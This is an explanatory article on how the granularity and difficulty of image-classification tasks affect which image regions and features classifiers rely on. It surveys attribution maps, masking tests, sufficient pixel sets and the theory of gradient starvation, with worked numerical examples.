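# How Classification Task Difficulty Affects the Evidence Image Classifiers Rely On

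## What task granularity, difficulty and evidence mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled example images. Someone has to choose the list, and the same picture can fit many different lists. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (Cole, Wilber and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph whose subject is at once an animal, a bird and a great horned owl.

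The classes a classifier must choose between affect which parts of that photograph it uses. Almost any trace of feathers or eyes is enough to separate animals from plants. The outline of a wing is enough to separate birds from fish, and the sky behind it may be too. Separating the great horned owl from other owls takes finer detail, such as the ear tufts or the barring on the breast. It is easy to confuse how specific the labels are with how hard the classes are to tell apart.

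### How a classifier gets from an image to an answer

Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, describe a classifier as two stages. The first turns the image, a grid of colour values, into a list of numbers that respond to features, meaning visual properties such as an edge, a speckled texture or the shape of a beak. The second combines these numbers into one raw score per class, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 3 for owl, 1 for hawk and 0 for gull give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

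Training adjusts both stages. For each labelled image, the program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.17 if the picture above shows an owl and 3.17 if it shows a gull. The program then shifts the network's weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this many times over the whole training set. The training data include only pixels and labels, not where the owl is or which of its markings matter, so any feature that lowers the loss can gain influence.

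### Label hierarchies and coarsening

Label granularity is how specific the class labels are, from coarse ("bird") to fine ("great horned owl"). A label hierarchy arranges the labels in a tree of "is a kind of" relations, with the most general class at the root and the most specific classes at the leaves. Cole and colleagues define coarsening as replacing a label with its parent in this tree. In the biological hierarchy, one step moves the owl's label from species to genus, and further steps move it to family, order, class, phylum and kingdom. At the root, every image has the same label.

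Cole and colleagues require that no label in the coarsened set be a descendant of another. If some owl photographs kept their species label while others were relabeled "bird", an owl photograph would have two correct labels.

Counting a label's steps from the root of the label tree is a fair measure of granularity only when equally specific labels are at the same depth. In iNatLoc500, the collection of animal photographs that Cole and colleagues assembled, every species is the same distance from the root. The tree behind OpenImages, another widely used collection, is less consistent. "Limousine" is below car, land vehicle and vehicle, while "bicycle wheel" is almost directly below the root, though neither is obviously more specific.

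Coarse labels also carry less information. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) note in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* that a person may correctly label a redshank, a wading bird, as a shorebird, a bird or an animal, but each label is less informative than the one before. When K classes are equally likely, a label carries log₂(K) bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. A label carries 1 bit with two classes, 3 bits with eight, and about 9 bits with 500 species. Splitting every class into two equally likely classes adds one bit.

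This number limits what a network can learn from the label. A network that ignores the picture and gives each of the K classes the same probability has a loss of log(K), using the natural logarithm, as training does. The loss cannot fall below zero, so training can reduce it by at most log(K). Once a network has extracted the one bit that separates birds from fish, registering the bird's species, age or posture barely reduces the loss further.

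The network can get that bit from the outline, the feathers or the water in the background, and the loss is the same whichever it uses. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) argues that a network trained with only the labels "cat" and "dog" can reach a low loss using the most common distinguishing features, such as the shape of the ears, and never learn the rarer ones.

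### Difficulty is a separate quantity

Task difficulty is how hard the classes are to tell apart from the images. Tran and colleagues estimate it from the information in the labels. They found this estimate a strong indicator of difficulty across several hundred tasks, but warn that it ignores the images and is only an approximation. *Evolutionary Data Measures* (2018), a study of text classification, describes an extreme case in which this kind of estimate fails. An artificial task has 1,000 classes, each made of 1,000 copies of a single random string. The label information is 6.91 nats, which suggests a very hard task, yet models scored 100%.

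Adding classes usually makes a task harder if nothing else changes. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) reports an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, in which the number of classes rose from 10 to 1,000 while the number of training images stayed the same. Difficulty, measured on the paper's own theoretical scale, grew by about five orders of magnitude. In *Few-Class Arena*, Cao, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet classes and found that accuracy rose as the number of classes fell.

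Visual similarity between classes can affect difficulty more than the number of classes does. Deng and colleagues compared 200 randomly chosen classes with 134 kinds of fungus, and accuracy was more than three times as high on the random classes. Their methods predate modern neural networks, so the size of the gap is only of historical interest, but the explanation still holds. Most wrong classes are easy to rule out because they look nothing like the right one, as with a German shepherd and a dishrag. The errors come from a few similar classes, such as the husky.

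The number of training images per class also matters. Cole and colleagues list about 30 per class for CUB, a standard set of 200 bird species, and an average of 1,281 for ImageNet. The number of images doesn't change how similar two gull species look, but a network has far less opportunity to find the mark that separates them when it has only 30 examples of each.

Images within one task also differ in difficulty. *Investigating Class-level Difficulty Factors in Multi-label Classification Problems* (2020) distinguishes the difficulty of a dataset, meaning how hard its classes are to tell apart, from that of an image, which earlier researchers had measured by how long people took to respond in a visual search. For example, an owl half hidden by branches at dusk is hard to classify even when the only alternative is a fish.

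Fine tasks are usually harder because their classes tend to be similar. Traffic signs are an exception. Cao and colleagues tested ten networks on a dataset whose 43 classes are all kinds of traffic sign, which makes them sibling classes (fine classes under the same coarser class), and the best network reached 99.87% accuracy. The best accuracy was 43.83% on 47 kinds of texture and 85.01% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. These datasets also differ in images per class, so similarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, neither the number of classes nor their place in a hierarchy would have predicted the order of these accuracies.

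The same complication affects experiments that coarsen labels. iNatLoc500 has 138,000 training images, an average of 276 per species. Grouping the species into 61 orders raises the average to about 2,260 images per class. It also reduces the number of classes and increases the visual differences between them. If the network then uses different parts of the image, granularity is only one of several possible causes. Claims about difficulty therefore need to specify whether difficulty is measured by accuracy, class similarity or number of classes.

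### Sufficient and necessary evidence

Evidence here means the image regions and visual features whose presence or removal changes a classifier's output. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define this more precisely by masking pixels. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still gives its original answer when everything else is masked. A set is necessary if masking only that set changes the answer. They call a set complete if it passes both tests. All three kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would also qualify. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies this definition of completeness to medical images.

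A region can be sufficient for a classification without being necessary. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided images into 49 patches and searched for the smallest groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. About 80% of ImageNet validation images had at least one sufficient region covering no more than roughly a fifth of the picture. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions were each enough for a confident "goldfinch" classification, and masking one of them would normally leave the others to support it. A small sufficient region is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the rest of the image.

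Whether evidence is necessary depends on how fine the label is. In one image from Kelly and Chockler, a network classifies a monkey as a colobus. Masking the "complete" set of pixels, which they locate around the muzzle, changes the answer to "guenon", another monkey. The muzzle was therefore necessary for "colobus" but not for the coarser label "monkey". This is a single image chosen as an illustration, but it shows why a claim about evidence has to state which label it concerns.

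Sufficiency is a property of a particular masked image, so a set of pixels that is enough to produce a label may no longer produce it as more of the original image is restored. Kelly and Chockler give an example in which a few pixels are enough for "ladybug", adding a few more changes the answer to "young newt", and the full image is again classified as "ladybug".

### Shortcuts, and why difficulty can push either way

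A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a network that recognises cows on grass but fails when the cows stand elsewhere. They also trained a simple network to separate stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The task can be solved by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. New test images with the original arrangement would not have revealed this, since all three rules classify them correctly.

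The following example uses invented numbers to show how a shortcut interacts with difficulty. Each task has two classes with equal numbers of photographs, so each label carries one bit of information.

Suppose water appears behind 90% of fish and 10% of birds. A classifier that labels every image with water "fish" and every other image "bird" is right for 90% of each class, so the background alone supplies about 0.53 of the one bit needed to tell fish from birds. Their bodies are also easy to tell apart, so a network can use the background, the bodies or both.

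Two species of gull that live on the same beaches are much more alike than fish and birds. Sand and sea appear equally often behind each species, so a network that used only the background would get 50% accuracy, which is chance. It can only do better by using the bird itself, perhaps the colour of the legs or the pattern of the wingtips.

In the final example, two warbler species look alike, but one is photographed among spruces 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. The background alone now gives 80% accuracy and about 0.28 bits of information about the species. If the birds are small and high in the canopy, their plumage is hard to see in most of the photographs, so the network can lower its loss more easily by using the trees. The gulls and the warblers are both fine-grained, visually similar pairs, but greater difficulty pushes the network towards the bird for the gulls and away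 from it for the warblers. The direction depends on how informative the background is and how clearly the bird can be seen.

### Three ways to vary the task

To study how the task affects the evidence, researchers can keep the images and change the training labels. *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (2020), for example, labels each bird photograph once by order and once by family. Any difference between the resulting networks comes from the labels, but relabelling also changes the number of classes and the number of images per class, as with iNatLoc500.

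Instead of retraining a network on different labels, researchers can keep it fixed and change the question they ask about it. For example, they can ask what supports "owl" rather than "hawk", and then what supports "owl" rather than "fish". The alternative, here "hawk" or "fish", is the comparison class. Because the network stays the same, this method shows how it uses the features it has already learned, but not which features it would have learned from other labels. Cole and colleagues tried both approaches on iNatLoc500. They retrained networks at each level of the hierarchy, and they also took a network trained on species and averaged its attribution maps for related species. An attribution map scores each image location by its estimated contribution to a class score.

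Comparing networks trained on different datasets is the easiest option, because the datasets and often the networks already exist, but its results are also the hardest to interpret. Besides their labels, a traffic-sign dataset and a bird dataset differ in their backgrounds, in how much of the frame the object fills and in the number of photographs per class. Any of these differences could change the evidence a network uses.

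## How the evidence a classifier uses is measured

Researchers can measure evidence by changing the image and recording how the classifier responds. They may mask a region, remove the colour or search for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the answer the same. These measures are causal because the researcher changes the image while the network stays fixed. Attribution maps and comparisons of internal representations are not causal because they are calculated from the intact image. A region can therefore score highly on an attribution map even if removing it has no effect on the classifier's response.

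All of these measures are harder to interpret when the classifiers being compared have different label sets. A network with two classes and one with 500 usually differ in accuracy and confidence, and either difference can shift the measurements even if both networks use the same parts of the image.

### Class activation maps

A convolutional network applies many small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where its pattern appears. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues showed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) how to turn these maps into a class activation map (CAM), which scores each position by how much it adds to one class's logit.

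Let fₖ(p) be the value of feature map k at grid position p. The network adds up each feature map over all positions:

Fₖ = Σₚ fₖ(p)

In practice it usually takes the average, which only changes the scale. The final layer multiplies each total by a learned weight wₖ for the class in question and adds the results to give the logit S. Putting the first formula into the second and swapping the order of the sums gives

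S = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ = Σₚ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

The inner sum is a single number for each position, and these numbers form the map:

M(p) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

The values of M add up to the logit, apart from a constant term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero.

An invented example has a grid of four positions and two feature maps. One map responds to beaks and has the value 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The other responds to water and has the value 3 at both bottom positions and 0 at the top. If the weights for "gull" are 2 for the beak and 1 for the water, the class's map is 8 at the top left, 0 at the top right and 3 at each bottom position. These values sum to a logit of 14, and the water supplies 6 of it, or 43%. If the weights for "owl" are 2 and −1, the same photograph gives a map of 8, 0, −3 and −3 and a logit of 2. Real maps also change with the class. For one photograph of a building, Zhou and colleagues'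 map for "dome" highlights the rounded top, and their map for "palace" highlights the flat part beneath it.

A CAM's grid is much coarser than the image. Cole and colleagues used a 28 by 28 grid for images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each value stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels, which may be wider than a gull's leg. Each value also depends on pixels outside its block. A CAM can therefore separate the bird from the beach more reliably than the eye from the base of the bill, and fine-grained tasks often depend on details of that size.

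CAM works only for networks that pool their feature maps just before the final layer. Grad-CAM, a widely used extension, replaces the weight wₖ with the average gradient of the logit with respect to feature map k, which measures how much the logit would change if the map's values rose slightly. It then sets negative values in the finished map to zero. At the last layer, Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor, as Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Finer-CAM*, whose own method maps the difference between two logits.

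Both methods explain one logit, but the classifier's answer depends on the differences between logits. For example, adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A map for "herring gull" can highlight the white body because the body raises the herring gull's logit, even if it raises the logits of other gulls just as much. The problem is smaller when the task is to distinguish birds from fish, which share fewer features.

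### Numbers read off a map

To compare thousands of attribution maps, researchers reduce each one to a few numbers. One is the background attribution ratio, which *Learning to Detour* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines as the attribution on background pixels divided by the attribution on all pixels. The paper uses this ratio on five common pairings of object and background, including boats on water and sheep on grass, to compare ways of training a network to rely less on the background. It also reports a "shortcut usage ratio", which divides object attribution by background attribution, so a higher value means less use of the shortcut, despite the name.

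The background attribution ratio depends on how much of the picture the object fills. If a bird covers 10% of the frame, a map that gives every pixel the same score has a ratio of 0.9, even though it doesn't favor the background. The ratio is more informative when compared with the background's share of the image area. Averaging attribution per pixel also corrects for size. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) uses segmentation software to divide each image into named parts and averages the attribution within each part. In a test with horses and zebras, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to the zebra photographs. The average attribution was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

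Hinns and Martens warn that a part's score means little on its own, because it depends on the map method, the dataset and the network. They therefore compare parts within an image or the same part across networks. A network trained on species and one trained on orders can have logits of quite different sizes, so comparing the background's rank among the parts is safer than comparing its raw score.

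The choice of map method can also distort the ratio. Kwon and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which starts from a black image, brightens it step by step into the real one, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies this average by the pixel's difference from black. A pure black pixel therefore scores zero regardless of how the network uses it, so a crow's pixels can score lower than a white gull's even if the network relies on both equally. Some scores are negative and can cancel positive ones, which can push the ratio below 0 or above 1.

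Other measures compare the map with a box a person has drawn around the object. Zhou and colleagues keep all positions above 20% of the map's maximum and draw a box around the largest connected patch. The overlap score is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Cole and colleagues count how often this score reaches 30%, 50% and 70%, and average the three results.

A low overlap can mean that the network used the background, or that it used only part of the object. If a map highlights only an owl's face, and the resulting box lies inside the true box and has a quarter of its area, the overlap is 25%, which fails all three thresholds. A box that contains the whole owl and three times as much foliage also scores 25%. Cole and colleagues therefore record three more quantities: the area of the predicted box relative to the true one, the activation inside the true box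 relative to the activation outside it, and the number of separate patches above the threshold. The face would give a small box with most of the activation inside the true one, while the foliage would give a large box with much of the activation outside.

Overlap scores also need a baseline. Photographers tend to put animals in the middle of the frame, so a fixed blob at the centre of every image scores well without any network. The blob scored 56.8 on the bird dataset CUB, compared with 63.0 for CAM, and 42.8 on iNatLoc500, compared with 60.2 for CAM trained on species. At each level of the hierarchy, Cole and colleagues chose the learning rate (the size of each training step) that gave the best boxes on a validation set. The chosen rate was ten times higher for genus than for species. Their scores therefore measure how well networks trained at each level can localise objects after tuning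 for localisation, which may differ from how well they do without it.

### Tests of whether a map reflects the network

An attribution map can look convincing and have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines everything in a picture. The filter uses no network, but its output resembled several popular kinds of attribution map.

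"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests of saliency maps. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that barely changes in either test cannot explain what the network learned. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed. Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same and failed.

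With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost immediately. A background ratio based on the scores' absolute values would therefore partly measure the image itself rather than the classifier's use of it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task influenced these conclusions. Adebayo and colleagues used images such as handwritten digits on an empty background. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should also rely on the digit. In that case, similar maps from the two networks are weak evidence about the saliency method.

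Yona and Greenfeld built tasks for which they knew which part of the image the network should use. In one, they randomly added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy. In the example maps for the same picture, each network's map highlighted the object it was trained to name, and both maps differed from that of an untrained network. This held for both plain gradients and Guided Backprop.

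This experiment keeps the images and changes the labels, which is close to the design needed to study granularity. It shows that a map can reflect a change of task when the evidence moves from one object to another. When the labels change from orders to species, the evidence may move only from a bird's outline to its wingtip, and these tests did not measure whether maps are precise enough to show that.

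*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation test to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and finds that randomising the weights changes the maps considerably. This result shows that the maps depend on the weights. It is not enough to support the paper's stronger conclusion that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees, because a method that consistently marked the wrong regions would also pass the test if the weights determined which regions it marked.

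A stricter test removes pixels in order of their scores. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, compared ten methods this way, including their own, SEAMS. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with the average colour, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, and tracked the probability of the correct class. If the score map is good, that probability should stay high through many replacements. They also ran a test called ROAD, which fills in removed pixels with noisy estimates from the surrounding ones so that the image looks more ordinary.

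SEAMS came first in both tests. One vision transformer gave the target class an average probability of 74.2% when it had only the top 10% of SEAMS pixels and the rest were filled in by ROAD, against 56.4% for the next best method. This is unsurprising, because SEAMS searches for small sets of pixels that preserve the output, which is nearly what the test measures. The other methods' relative scores depended heavily on the test. Extremal Perturbations scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients on deletion, 55.7 against 54.0, but far lower in the ROAD test, 23.7% against 51.0%. The ten methods include neither CAM nor Grad-CAM, so the comparison doesn't show how far to trust the maps in Cole and colleagues' experiments.

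### Masking and replacing regions

Masking tests the effect of a region directly. The researcher covers the background or the object, reruns the classifier and compares its accuracy with that on the original images. The researcher can instead paste the object onto another background, as in the ImageNet-9 benchmark, which has nine coarse classes.

Removing one region at a time can miss redundant evidence, as with the goldfinch photograph in which three separate regions were each enough. Suppose accuracy is 95% on full images, 94% without the background and 90% with the background alone. The one-point drop from removing the background would suggest that it hardly matters, even though it is nearly sufficient by itself. A complete test therefore needs to measure accuracy both without the region and with that region alone.

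Whatever replaces the removed part of an image can also affect the classifier's answer. A black bird-shaped hole still shows the bird's outline, and a large grey area may have unpredictable effects because the classifier never saw one in training. Replacing the background with another scene avoids the blank area, but the new scene is also evidence. Spruce trees behind a gull may favour the wrong answer, "warbler", when the task is to name the species, but the correct answer, "bird", when the only choices are bird and fish.

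Even when backgrounds are swapped only between images of the same class, the swap tends to change the image more if the classes are broad. A gull given the background of another "bird" image may end up in a forest, in a garden or on a lake, while one given the background of another "herring gull" image will probably end up on another beach. The species classifier may then seem to depend less on the background because the background changed less. Testing both classifiers on the same altered images makes the comparison fairer.

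Accuracy can also mislead when one task is harder than the other. Suppose removing the background reduces the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by 2 logit points in both tasks. If "owl" led "fish" by 6 points, it still leads by 4, and the answer stays the same. If "herring gull" led another gull class by 1 point, it now trails by 1, and the answer is wrong. The background contributed equally to both decisions, but accuracy falls only in the harder task. Recording changes in both the lead and accuracy reveals this, although the comparison is still rough because typical logit sizes vary between networks.

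A related measure from Zhang and colleagues is the drop in the correct class's probability after masking a map's highest-scoring pixels, minus the drop in the most similar class's probability. Masking a feature that both classes share therefore counts for less. In an easy task, the most similar class may have almost no probability to begin with, in which case the measure mostly reflects the drop for the correct class.

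### Suppressing one kind of feature

A researcher can also weaken one kind of feature across the whole image instead of covering a region. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disrupt shape by shuffling square tiles of the image, reduce texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving strong edges, and remove colour by converting the image to grey. They then measure how much accuracy remains.

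These changes are causal interventions, but they do not isolate a feature perfectly. On 800 ImageNet images, the smoothing filter reduced texture to 0.52 of its original level by the paper's measure, but it also lowered the shape measure to 0.80. Shuffling the tiles creates artificial edges where they meet, and it can leave small shapes intact. With a six-by-six grid, each tile of a 224-pixel image is about 37 pixels wide, so the pattern on a gull's wingtip may survive inside one tile even though the bird's outline is broken up. A species classifier that uses the shape of small markings could then appear not to need shape.

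Raw falls in accuracy are misleading when the number of classes differs, because guessing is right half the time with two classes and 1% of the time with 100. When they compare datasets, Burgert and colleagues therefore rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and the original accuracy becomes 1:

retained performance = (suppressed accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Suppose that removing texture lowers accuracy from 95% to 75% in a task with two classes, and from 80% to 45% in a task with 100. Accuracy falls by 20 points in the first task and 35 in the second. The first task retains (75 − 50) / (95 − 50) of its accuracy above chance, and the second retains (45 − 1) / (80 − 1), both about 0.56. Dividing the new accuracy by the old one instead gives 0.79 and 0.56, which makes the second task look much more dependent on texture. Burgert and colleagues use this simpler ratio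 to compare people with networks, but it doesn't cause the same problem there because everyone chooses among the same 16 categories.

The formula sets chance at one divided by the number of classes, which is too low for accuracy over all images when some classes are much larger than others. iNatLoc500 is nearly balanced at the level of species, but the largest of its five phyla contains 93,576 of its 138,000 training images. On images with these proportions, a classifier that always predicted that phylum would be right 68% of the time, rather than the 20% the formula gives. If accuracy fell from 95% to 75%, the retained performance would be 0.73 with chance at 20% but only 0.26 with chance at 68%. Averaging the accuracies of the individual classes avoids the problem, because always predicting one phylum then scores 20%.

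Classifiers with equal retained performance can still retain different shares of their information about the label. If all classes are equally common and the errors fall evenly on the wrong classes, the answers in the two-class example carry 0.71 bits about the label before suppression and 0.19 bits after it, so 26% remains. In the 100-class example, they carry 4.60 bits before and 2.00 bits after, so 44% remains. The rescaling makes accuracies comparable, but a score of 0.56 in both tasks does not prove that both depend equally on texture.

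Researchers can sometimes avoid rescaling by scoring both classifiers on the same coarse classes. Burgert and colleagues compared ImageNet networks with people by adding up the probabilities of all the fine classes in each of their 16 categories. Researchers could likewise add up a species network's probabilities within each order and compare the results with those of a network trained on orders. Both networks would then have the same chance accuracy and the same definition of a correct answer.

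### Smallest sufficient sets of pixels

The size of the smallest sufficient set measures how much of an image a classifier needs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, look for a minimal set of pixels S such that

probability of the class, given only S ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold such as 0.99 and the average value over all images replaces every pixel outside S. Their algorithm starts with the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the class's probability least. The last pixels left are the strongest evidence, and the set contains as many of them as the network needs to reach the threshold. Because the search makes only one removal at a time, it may miss an even smaller set elsewhere in the image.

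Carter and colleagues applied this method to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten coarse classes such as birds and ships. The average sufficient set covered less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels, and people could not recognise anything in what remained. On average, the networks were slightly more confident on the strongest 5% of pixels than on the full images. New networks trained only on such pixels lost little accuracy when they classified new pictures reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the pixels carry real statistical patterns in the dataset. The positions of the pixels may explain part of the result, because a trained network guided their selection and their arrangement alone could reveal the class.

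The sufficient sets were specific to one network. One network classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second network with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, classified them with 25.8% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Two networks with other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. A species network and an order network may therefore have different sufficient sets for reasons that have little to do with their labels. To check, a researcher has to train several networks on each set of labels and see whether sufficient sets differ more between networks trained on different labels than between networks trained on the same labels.

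A fixed threshold is also easier to reach in tasks with fewer classes. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 requires the correct class's logit to exceed the other by ln(99), or about 4.6. With 500 classes, if all the wrong classes have the same logit, the correct one must exceed it by ln(99 × 499), or about 10.8. The 500-class network may therefore need more pixels to reach 0.99, even if each pixel contributes as much as in the two-class network. Setting the threshold relative to the confidence on the full image, like the 90% that Shitole and colleagues used, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

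SEAMS, the 2026 method from Trędowicz and colleagues, replaces the pixel-by-pixel search with gradual optimisation. It gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. Over 2,000 steps, it adjusts these values to keep the network's output close to the original while penalising the share of the image kept. Most values end up near 0 or 1. Trędowicz and colleagues stress that the kept pixels are sufficient only when the rest of the image is filled in this way, so the blurred surroundings may still contribute evidence.

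One study compared a vision transformer with a convolutional network on the same ImageNet photographs. The overlap between masks was about 0.6 when the search was repeated on one network, but 0.13 between the two networks. The study attributes the difference to the networks' designs. However, the repeated searches used the same trained network, and Carter and colleagues' results suggest that retraining one design could also change the pixels a great deal. Without retrained copies, the comparison shows that these two networks need different pixels, but not that their designs are the reason.

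### Comparing internal representations

Researchers can also compare how two networks represent a set of images internally. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, does this without matching the networks' individual units. The researcher shows both networks the same images and records the activity of one layer in each network as a list of numbers for each image. Within each network, the researcher then calculates how different the lists are for every pair of images. A common measure of difference is 1 minus the correlation between the two lists. This produces a table of differences for each network, and the correlation between the two tables measures how similarly the networks represent the images.

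Photographs of a herring gull, a black-backed gull, an owl and a trout form six pairs. A network trained to separate birds from fish may represent the three birds similarly and the trout differently. A network trained on species also has to separate the two gulls, so the two networks' tables will differ most for that pair.

The analysis describes what information a network encodes, but not which part of the image it came from. One network could separate gulls from owls by their beaks and another by the beach behind the gulls, and both could produce the same table. Conversely, training pushes images with the same label together in the last layers, so a network trained to tell birds from fish and one trained to identify species will differ there even if they use the same pixels. Differences in earlier layers are more informative when compared with the differences between networks retrained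 on the same labels.

A layer may also contain information that has no effect on the network's answer. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the deeper layers of networks contained information about shape that the networks did not consistently use for classification. To find out whether a network uses such information, a researcher has to change the layer's activity or the image and see whether the output changes.

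Trędowicz and colleagues also used SEAMS to find sufficient sets that preserve a network's internal summary of the image instead of a class probability. In their examples, preserving the summary produced compact masks over the object, while preserving the class probability picked out the details that distinguish the class.

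## Why labels decide which features are learned

Once a network predicts the label confidently from one feature, it barely learns a second feature that predicts the same label, because little loss remains to be reduced. A network needs fewer features to predict coarse labels confidently than to predict fine ones.

### How the training signal fades

In a task with two classes, let m be the lead of the correct class's logit over the other one, and p the probability of the correct class. The loss on one image, and the slope that training follows to reduce it, are

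loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

slope = −1 / (1 + e^m) = −(1 − p)

Each training step adds up the contributions of many images, each scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This factor is 0.5 when the two logits are equal, 0.12 when the correct class leads by 2, and 0.018 when it leads by 4. An image that the network already classifies well therefore does little to strengthen the features it contains.

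*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its example, every image of a class contains one feature, only some contain a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. But the trained network is not confident about an image that has only the second feature, because learning the first removed most of the training signal for learning the second.

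A small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate.

Fine labels keep the signal going for longer. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show that the loss on fine labels splits exactly into two parts:

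fine loss = coarse loss + intra-class loss

The second part penalises confusion between sibling classes. Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a poodle a probability of 0.45 for "poodle", 0.45 for other dog breeds and 0.10 for cats. The fine loss is −ln(0.45), or 0.80. The coarse loss is −ln(0.90), or 0.11, and the remaining 0.69 is intra-class loss. A network trained with only the labels "dog" and "cat" has little left to learn from this photograph, whereas one trained with breed labels can remove most of its loss only by using features that distinguish poodles from other dogs.

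### Common features and subclass features

Hong, Cui and colleagues proved a theorem about this effect in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), revised in 2024 as *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* They model an image as a set of patches, each a list of d numbers. There are two coarse classes, such as dogs and cats, with k subclasses each. Each coarse class has one feature common to all its subclasses, and each subclass has one feature of its own. All features are perpendicular vectors of equal length, so none resembles another or is stronger.

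An easy dog image has about equal numbers of patches showing the common dog feature and its breed's feature, placed at random among patches of faint noise. A hard image has no patches showing the common feature. It has its breed's feature, weak traces of the cat feature, and one patch of much stronger noise. A real example would be a close-up of fur with no ears in view.

The network has two layers. Each class has its own group of detectors, which compare their weights with every patch and output zero unless the match is good enough. A class's logit is the sum of its detectors' outputs. Hong and colleagues train one such network on the two coarse labels and another on all 2k subclass labels, both with the usual loss and only easy images. They test both networks on predicting the coarse label. The second network's prediction is the coarse class that contains the subclass with the highest logit.

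At the start, random weights make the network respond about equally to common and subclass features. Under coarse labels, every dog image strengthens the detectors of the common dog feature, but only one dog image in k contains the feature of any given breed. The common-feature detectors therefore grow about k times as fast. By the time these detectors make the network confident, the network's response to the common feature is on the order of log(d), and its response to a breed's feature is at most on the order of log(d)/k. The theorem assumes that k is large enough for log(d)/k to approach zero as d grows.

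Under fine labels, "poodle" has its own logit and its own detectors. Every poodle image contains both the common dog feature and the poodle feature, so the detectors for both features grow at similar speeds and become strong.

According to the theorem, both networks' error rates on the coarse question approach zero for easy images as d grows. For hard images, the error of the network trained with fine labels also approaches zero, but the error of the network trained with coarse labels stays above a fixed level for any number of training steps polynomial in d.

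### A worked case with ten breeds

Suppose the training set has 1,000 dog photographs, 100 for each of ten breeds, and 1,000 cat photographs divided in the same way. Suppose also that all the dogs share an ear shape, while only the poodles have a curly coat. Before training, the classifier gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of 0.5 each, so under the theory's update rule each dog photograph adds 0.5 to the detectors it activates. In relative terms, the ear detectors first gain 1,000 × 0.5 = 500, and the coat detectors gain 100 × 0.5 = 50.

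If this ratio holds, the response to the coat is only 0.4 when the response to the ears reaches 4. An ordinary poodle photograph then gives "dog" a lead of 4.4 and a probability of 98.8%, and its contribution to further training falls from 0.5 to 0.012. A close-up of the coat gives "dog" a lead of only 0.4 and a probability of 60%. A cat-like pattern elsewhere in the close-up that adds 0.5 to the "cat" logit would change the answer to "cat".

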